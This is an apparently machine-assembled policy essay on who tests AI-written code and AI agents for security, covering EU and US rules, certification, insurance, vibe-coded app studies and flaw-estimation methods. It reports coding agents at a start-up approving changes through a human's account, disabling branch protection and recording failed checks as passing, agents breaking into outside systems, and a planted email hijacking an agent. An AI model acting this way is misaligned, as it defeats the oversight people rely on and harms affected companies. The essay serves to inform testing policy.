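| Ordinary | A photo editor | The maker |
| Important, class I | A password manager | The maker if it fully applies approved standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | A firewall | Always an outside body |
| Critical | A smartcard | An official certification scheme where the EU requires one, otherwise as for class II |

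Important open-source products can use self-assessment if their makers publish the technical documentation. This spares volunteer projects from paying for an outside assessment and lets anyone check the documents, though such checks are voluntary.

The Act requires makers to test their products regularly, but assessing whether a product meets the requirements is closer to an audit than to an attack. A maker that has misunderstood a security problem could repeat the mistake when it assesses its own product. The Act doesn't distinguish between human-written and AI-written code, so a company could have a coding agent write an ordinary product, use the same model to help assess it, and still follow the prescribed procedure.

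### Rules aimed at AI developers

| Rule | What triggers it | What must be tested | Who may test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developing a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The model | The developer and, under the Code, outside evaluators, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office |
| California's frontier AI law | Being a large developer of the most capable models | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer sets out | The developer decides | State officials, and the public in summary |
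| White House accord | Signing it | Controls, monitoring and detection | An outside auditor or evaluator, as well as an internal team | A committee of the company's board |

The AI Act is the only one of these that legally requires adversarial testing. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must do and document this testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that covers the leading companies' models. The Act itself lets developers test their own models.

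The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, goes further by requiring developers that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models too. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to another already shown to be safe. It is also exempt if it searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

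These duties apply to the model, but most agents are products that other companies build on top of one. The Act has separate requirements for AI systems in listed high-risk uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring but not ordinary email assistance. For most of these uses, the developer does its own assessment.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so, though having to disclose this publicly may still encourage outside testing. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

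States can also act after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can reveal internal evidence, but it usually begins long after a test would have been most useful.

### The White House accord

The main federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The heads of several other technology companies, including Microsoft's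 Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

The accord describes four layers of protection. A company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should also prevent models from breaking into other systems, as several had done that summer.

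Under the third layer, which is the most relevant here, an outsider must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That could leave out whether the company intended the right things. If a company decided to monitor only a tenth of its agents' activity, an evaluator could confirm that the monitoring worked as intended without objecting that the rest was unmonitored.

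The accord also leaves most questions about independence open. It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or require a particular test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The quoted commitments do not stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor and keeping the report private. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps, but they would be setting the standards for their own inspections.

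The accord has nevertheless had some effect. OpenAI said its agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord, although the companies had promised outsiders more access earlier in September. The accord also says that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

An earlier federal effort is harder to judge. The White House met leading AI companies in August to clarify the rules for their most capable models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the outcome stayed confidential, which annoyed smaller AI companies. This secrecy keeps developers who haven't seen a test from preparing for it and outsiders from knowing whether anyone has passed.

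### Certificates, insurance and purchase contracts

A company that buys an agent can demand a test even when no law requires one, for example by asking for a certificate. AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for agents from the AI Underwriting Company, which also sells insurance for them. It requires outside testers to attack the agent at least every three months, including with prompt injection, and an accredited auditor to check the developer's other safeguards. The developer gets the detailed results and can show customers the certificate.

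Quarterly attacks on the agent itself fit the risk much better than a yearly test of the network around it. The link to insurance could also help, because an insurer that certifies an unsafe agent may have to pay for the damage. But the insurer also earns money by attracting more customers, and it may take years of claims to show whether its tests predict losses. A certificate doesn't show which attacks succeeded or how many times the testers tried, so a buyer also needs the test report.

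Insurance gives a company a reason to test only if the policy covers AI, and some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require explicit cover and audits when they buy from leading AI developers. The idea is sensible, although some contributors to the proposal work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from clearer demand for AI insurance.

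Purchase contracts can pass a legal duty on to a supplier. Under DORA, a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must oblige the supplier to take part in the bank's threat-led tests and to let the bank and its supervisor inspect it. Under the card standard, a provider that hosts many customers on shared systems must either let them run their own penetration tests or give them evidence of comparable ones. The provider can redact that evidence but must include enough to prove that the tests met the standard.

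### Learning later that a test went wrong

A contract can also cover faults discovered after a test. The misconfigured environments behind the summer's incidents belonged to a supplier that served several AI developers, so a fault found in one customer's test could affect another's. A typical contract requires the tester to report problems in the customer's own test, but may not cover faults found in another customer's.

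A commentary in SC Media proposes three additions to testing contracts:

- The tester keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the list of targets and the settings of the model and its safeguards.
- The tester notifies every customer whose runs passed through a faulty environment, even if it found the fault during someone else's test.
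- A customer can ask the tester to check all its past runs against the faulty version and report which ones it affected.

Suppose a company has its agent tested in March, and in June the tester discovers that one version of the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. With good records, the tester can look up which runs used that version. Otherwise, the logs may be gone, and the staff who ran the test may not know which settings applied.

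The right to such a check would help small customers most, because a leading AI developer can usually get answers from its testing partner without it. Limiting notices to serious faults in environments the customer used would keep the number of notices manageable.

The proposal would still work only if somebody discovered the fault, and the contract would need to specify how long the tester must keep its records. The customer should also be able to demand a new test, because an agent with unexpected internet access might have found the answers online. If the agent broke into an outside company's systems, these terms would give that company no right to be told, because it has no contract with the tester.

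### Testers who have no contract

Many useful findings come from people nobody hired. Their legal position depends mainly on whose computers they test. Hacktron could attack vinext on sites it had set up itself, because the code was public. Wiz examined Moltbook's live service uninvited, which is legally riskier. Accessing someone else's computer without authorisation can be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, even with good intentions.

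Researchers have some legal protection. A company's bug bounty rules normally authorise testing within a stated scope. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work to find or fix a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm.

The department can change that policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It covers security flaws, so it may not help someone who makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice or tests it for racial bias. A company can also close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use. Researchers who use an AI tester may also be responsible if it attacks something they didn't mean to test.

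The EU's Code of Practice offers evaluators more specific protection. Developers that sign it promise not to take legal action or retaliate against independent evaluators who study their models after release, provided the evaluators avoid deliberate disruption, respect users' data and follow the developer's disclosure rules. Those rules can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The promise binds only developers that sign, so it doesn't cover every company that builds an agent on one of their models.

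Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith testing and auditing, provided testers follow established good practice. Without that condition, the exemption could protect criminals who claim they were only doing research. The details would still be difficult to settle. For example, a tester may need to open one private record to prove that a flaw is real, but has no good reason to download a million.

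### A payment service and an email agent

Suppose a large European bank, directly supervised by the European Central Bank, uses coding agents to write a new card-payment service. Suppose also that a start-up with ten employees sells an agent that reads and answers people's email and books their appointments. The start-up built the agent on another company's model and uses a payment firm to charge its customers.

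| | Bank's payment service | Start-up's email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Card standard | Penetration tests every year and after significant changes | No penetration test, because the payment firm handles the card data |
| DORA | Yearly tests, and threat-led tests by outsiders every three years | Nothing directly, but a bank that buys the agent may demand tests |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably outside it, because the bank runs the service itself | Self-assessment if customers install it as a product, but a purely online service may fall outside |
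| AI Act's adversarial testing | None for the payment code | The model's developer must test the model, but nobody has to test the finished agent |
| White House accord | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the model's developer signed it |
| AIUC-1 | Little use for a service that is not an agent | Voluntary |

Outsiders will therefore attack the bank's service repeatedly, and an authority will see a summary of what they find in a threat-led test. But the bank could launch the service before any of these attacks. The card standard requires a test after a significant change, and DORA explicitly requires a vulnerability assessment before deployment only for certain institutions that settle or hold trades. The threat-led test might come up to three years after launch.

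The start-up's one general duty in Europe comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires companies that handle personal data to test their security regularly when the risk calls for it. The law doesn't specify that the tester must come from outside the company or that the tests must include prompt injection. The start-up could therefore scan its servers every month and never test how its agent handles a malicious email.

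Yet the agent could cause serious harm. Many services, including some financial ones, let people reset a password through an emailed link. An attacker who took control of the agent with a planted message could use these links to get into a customer's other accounts. The model developer's tests might have found the model resistant to planted messages, but they wouldn't have covered the start-up's tools and permissions, or software bugs like the ones CAISI used against ChatGPT Agent.

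The start-up may have to accept much more testing to sell to the bank. If the bank used the agent for a critical or important function, such as handling customers' payment instructions, DORA's contract terms would apply and the agent could face a 12-week attack. If bank employees used it only to arrange meetings, the bank could still ask for a penetration test or an AIUC-1 certificate, but those terms would not require either, even if the agent had the same access to email.

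## What goes untested

No law requires anyone to test the start-up's finished email agent by attacking it, and nobody keeps a list of untested systems. The evidence on how much goes untested comes from surveys, scans and studies of public code, each covering a small part of the field. In the first three rows below, most of the figures count ordinary tests and code reviews rather than attacks.

| | Tested by the author | Tested by an internal team | Tested by an outsider | Results published |
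|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from large firms | Unknown | At one company, people reviewed 68% of changes | Where a law or contract requires it | Unknown, and the main rules don't require it |
| Code from small firms and non-programmers | Unknown | Unknown, apart from one start-up | By researchers who scan for public apps | Mostly as totals |
| Open-source contributions by agents | About 50% to 60% of changes include tests | Often by AI reviewers; figures for people conflict | Open to anyone, but how often is unknown | Tests and reviews are public |
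| Commercial agents | Unknown for 25 of 30 | Unknown for 25 of 30 | Documented for 3 of 30 | Some internal results for 5 of 30 |
| Agents used only inside a company | Unknown | Known at a few AI developers | Known at a few AI developers | In part, by the same developers |
| Groups of interacting agents | Unknown | One start-up studied its own | Unknown | That one study |

### Code from firms

Most company code is private, so we have to rely on surveys. In the vendor survey *When AI writes the code, who validates its security?*, 20% of developers said they often or always find vulnerabilities in AI-assisted code after deployment, and another 31% said they sometimes do. The survey doesn't account for organisation size, so it can't give separate figures for large and small firms.

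The survey described in the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* samples organisations at random and includes the smallest, which many other surveys leave out. According to Intertek's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*, 48% of large businesses review the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of micro businesses. A review may be only a questionnaire, so the share of businesses that test the software they buy is probably lower. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 42% of micro businesses reported breaches, compared with 69% of large ones, but some of that difference may be because micro businesses have nobody to notice them.

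*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) presents unusually detailed records from Bashi AI, a financial technology start-up with three engineers, where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 to 16 October 2026, the firm's rules required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main product. All 263 changes not made by bots formally met this rule, but 71 of them (27%) had only an approval that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account.

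### Apps made by vibe coding

People who can't program can now describe an app to an AI system and publish the result, which is called vibe coding. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, identified 8,695 web apps on the code-sharing site GitHub that AI had written almost entirely. They found 984 of these live online and examined a random 200. Four AI audits looked for flaws in each app, another agent tried to exploit the flaws they reported, and two people then had to agree that each flaw was real.

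This process confirmed 1,186 flaws, about two-thirds of them of critical or high severity. At least one flaw turned up in 91% of the apps. Some of the makers were probably programmers, since Deng and colleagues selected apps by how much of the code AI had written. All the apps were open source, and private ones could be more or less secure.

Security companies' scans warrant more caution. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports a critical flaw in only 173 of the apps (16%), and about half of all the findings were low-severity or informational.

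Accounts of another scan, by the Israeli company Red Access, disagree on what it counted. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. A Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* says that 5,000 apps had virtually no security and that around 40% of them exposed sensitive data, which would be about 2,000. Axios confirmed several cases itself, including one that exposed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

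### Open-source contributions by agents

Public projects leave much better records. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 50.4% of those that changed the program's code included no changes to its tests. Some of these didn't need any, because they mostly edited documentation. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java but only 27.0% in Python. Coverage was worst for error-handling code, where tests missed more than 80% of the lines in both languages. This gap is worrying because attackers often send input that a program doesn't expect.

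People leave tests out of their changes about as often as agents do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects. Tests were changed in 60.1% of those involving an agent and 59.4% of the others. Among changes of the same size in the same project, those involving an agent were somewhat more likely to include tests.

Studies disagree about how often people review agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of agents' pull requests had a review, but 57.6% of those had only AI reviewers, which leaves about 30% with a recorded human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests were merged without a recorded human review. Differences in which agents were studied may explain much of the gap,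 since Kraishan found review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's. People may also read a change without leaving a comment.

All these counts depend on knowing which requests came from agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) identified 27,842 requests from "silent" agents and 199,343 from people. Counting the silent agents' requests as human would have mislabelled about 12% of the resulting human sample.

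### The AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the best count of tests on commercial agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They chose 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025, searched for public information about each and asked the developers for corrections. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23, and only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex had documented outside tests. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself instead of the underlying model.

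The lack of a published report doesn't prove that no test took place. An outside firm ran a penetration test on HubSpot's Breeze, for example, but HubSpot gave no methods or results. Eighteen of the 30 also had a bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws. Still, a buyer can't rely on a test that nobody has described.

Outside testing has grown since the Index came out a year ago. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that reported large differences in December 2026 in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. But the Index excludes agents that companies use only internally, and no comparable count of those exists. Outsiders have examined some internal agents at the leading AI developers, but those companies are not typical.

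Groups of agents are the least studied. UK AISI describes even agent testing in general as "nascent" in its account of a joint exercise.

### Systems that change after the test

More testing of the same kind would fill in some of the unknown cells, but it would not help much with a system that changes after it is tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

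An agent can change even if its seller does nothing. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and nine let customers choose between providers. An agent that offers three models and ten optional tools has 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible configurations, of which a tester might try five.

Changes to code can also undo its protections. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 flaws they studied to repairs that made an error disappear by weakening a security control. In one app, the repair for a login error added a second way to log in, using a fixed password. Another 110 flaws came from protection that covered only part of the code. One agent added a key check to an app's new functions but left 11 older ones open. A test of only the new functions would have missed this.

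After a program changes, its old tests may still pass but not check the new behaviour. Milanese and colleagues found that agents' pull requests added tests more often than humans' did, but were less likely to modify or delete existing ones. They cite a benchmark in which agents did worst at updating tests that were outdated in this way.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state its assumptions and expire when one of them stops being true. Manji shows how to automate a simple version of this. For each code change, a program checked whether the approval and the passing test applied to the exact version that was merged. Over about two and a half weeks, 24 of 332 changes failed. A company could do the same for attacks on an agent by recording the model, tools and permissions with every result. If the agent gains permission to send payments, the old result would not cover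 payments.

### Flaws between components

A flaw can also arise between parts that each pass their own tests. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) gives an example from websites that host AI apps. A user lets a harmless portrait app use the camera. The permission persists, so a malicious app on the same site can later use the camera without asking. Testing the portrait app would not reveal this flaw, because the app works as intended.

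At Bashi AI, the weakness was in the link between the agents and the accounts they used. GitHub enforced the approval rule correctly, but the rule depended on each account representing a person. The agents also had Manji's administrative powers, and in late September they switched the protection off around individual changes. On another occasion, a script recorded failed checks as passing. In October, an agent merged a chain of changes in under a minute through working copies that the rule didn't cover.

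Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impossible. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the order in which they act may matter too. Often nobody can test the whole system. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company that sells tools for building agents can't foresee every use, and its customer can't inspect the model. Testers can still concentrate on the points where one component trusts another, such as a shared account, an inherited permission or a message between agents.

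### Rules that nobody wrote down

Deng and colleagues attribute 658 flaws, or 55.5% of the total, to security rules that the user never stated. Many of these rules are standard, such as storing passwords in scrambled form, and a competent tester will check them anyway.

A simple reminder helps with the standard rules. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations behind 70 of the flaws and had an agent repeat each task three times under each of eight conditions. With a short, ordinary request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Asking for production-ready code cut this to 11.0%. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used its own judgement less.

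Other rules are known only to the owner, and even a skilled tester can't discover them by testing. Base44, one of the platforms in the Red Access scan, told Axios that the owners of two supposedly exposed apps had made them public on purpose. A scan can show that a shipping timetable is public but not whether it should be, so someone has to ask the owner before the test.

### Estimating what remains

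Two testers who work separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, so together they have found 25. The second tester found half of the first tester's 20. If the second tester finds half of all the flaws, then 15 is half of the total. The total is therefore 30, and five flaws remain unfound. In general, the estimate is

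*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each tester found and *m* is the number in common. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. With numbers this small, chance alone leaves a wide margin, from 25 flaws to about 36.

The calculation assumes that the second tester is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first tester found it. If the two share blind spots, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Suppose the program has 60 flaws, and neither tester can recognise 30 of them. The testers could find 20 and 15 of the other 30, with 10 in common. The formula would again give a total of 30, implying that five flaws remain to be found, when 35 do.

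The next table keeps the same two lists and uses the earlier formula for correlated failure to work out the total.

| Correlation between the testers | Total flaws | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.19, as in the earlier example of easy and hard flaws | 36 | 11 |
| 0.31, as between Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment | 44 | 19 |
| 0.5 | About 110 | About 85 |

The lists alone don't show which row applies, so five is best treated as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high if the testers divided the program between them, because that division would itself reduce the number of findings they share.

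Deng and colleagues had two outside researchers re-examine 20 of their apps without seeing the first results. The researchers found nothing new, which by the formula would mean that no flaws remained. Deng and colleagues more cautiously put the miss rate below 15%, because when something happens in none of 20 cases, its true rate is probably below 3/20. But the 20 cases are apps, so this limit applies to the share of apps with a missed flaw, not the share of flaws missed. The two researchers could also find only flaws they were able to recognise. The original audits used Claude Code on apps that Claude Code had written, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias.

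Comparing the testers' report with flaws found in other ways helps show how much the testers missed. If customers and attackers find six flaws over the next year that were present during the test, and the testers had reported only two of them, the testers probably missed far more than five.

### Whether to test everything

Having outsiders test every system would be too expensive if people had to check the results. According to Deng and colleagues, users of one platform, Lovable, were creating more than 100,000 apps a day in early 2026. The AI audits and exploit attempts left about six suspected flaws per app for people to review. If 11% of Lovable's new apps went live, as in the GitHub sample, and two reviewers each spent half an hour on every suspected flaw, checking those apps alone would take nearly 9,000 people working eight-hour days.

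Many of those tests would also be pointless. One of the exposed apps Red Access found was a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium. A list of flaws may not help someone who can't read the code. Professional maintainers already have more reported flaws than they can fix.

This is a good argument against having people test every app, but measures that take less work would cover a lot. Researchers told Axios that some of the platforms made apps public by default, so changing that one setting could protect thousands of apps. Even people who can't repair an app can take it offline, and several of the exposed apps disappeared within days of a warning. Testing a random sample is also practical. The 200 apps that Deng and colleagues examined are enough to estimate what share of the 984 live apps have a detectable flaw, to within about four percentage points.

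### Setting priorities

Limited testing time could go first to the systems that would do the most harm, the ones most exposed to strangers, or the ones that can do the most without approval. These lead to different choices:

| System | Harm if it fails | Who can reach it | What it can do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple's holiday planner | Small | Anyone | Show its data |
| Hospital app with notes on patients | Serious | Anyone, if left public | Show its data |
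| Start-up's email agent | Serious | Anyone who can send an email | Answer messages and make bookings |
| Coding agent inside a company | Serious | Mostly staff | Change software |

Ranking by harm makes the most sense in principle, but it depends on the owner's judgement, and the maker of a hospital app may not realise that the app is exposing patients' data. Exposure is much easier to measure, because a scanner can do it. But ranking by exposure puts the holiday planner level with the hospital app and the internal coding agent last, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own research network.

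Ranking systems by their ability to act would catch those agents. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the agent, to level 5, where the user only watches. They put Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, at levels 4 and 5, and found no outside tests or safety evaluations of it. But this ranking would put the hospital app near the bottom, because it only displays information.

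Adding the three scores would let low exposure cancel out a dangerous ability to act. A simpler rule would require an outside test for any system that could do serious harm and that either accepts input from strangers or can act without approval. This rule would cover everything in the table except the holiday planner. Companies would also need to know which systems they have. Red Access found the exposed apps while looking for AI tools that its customers' employees were using without permission.
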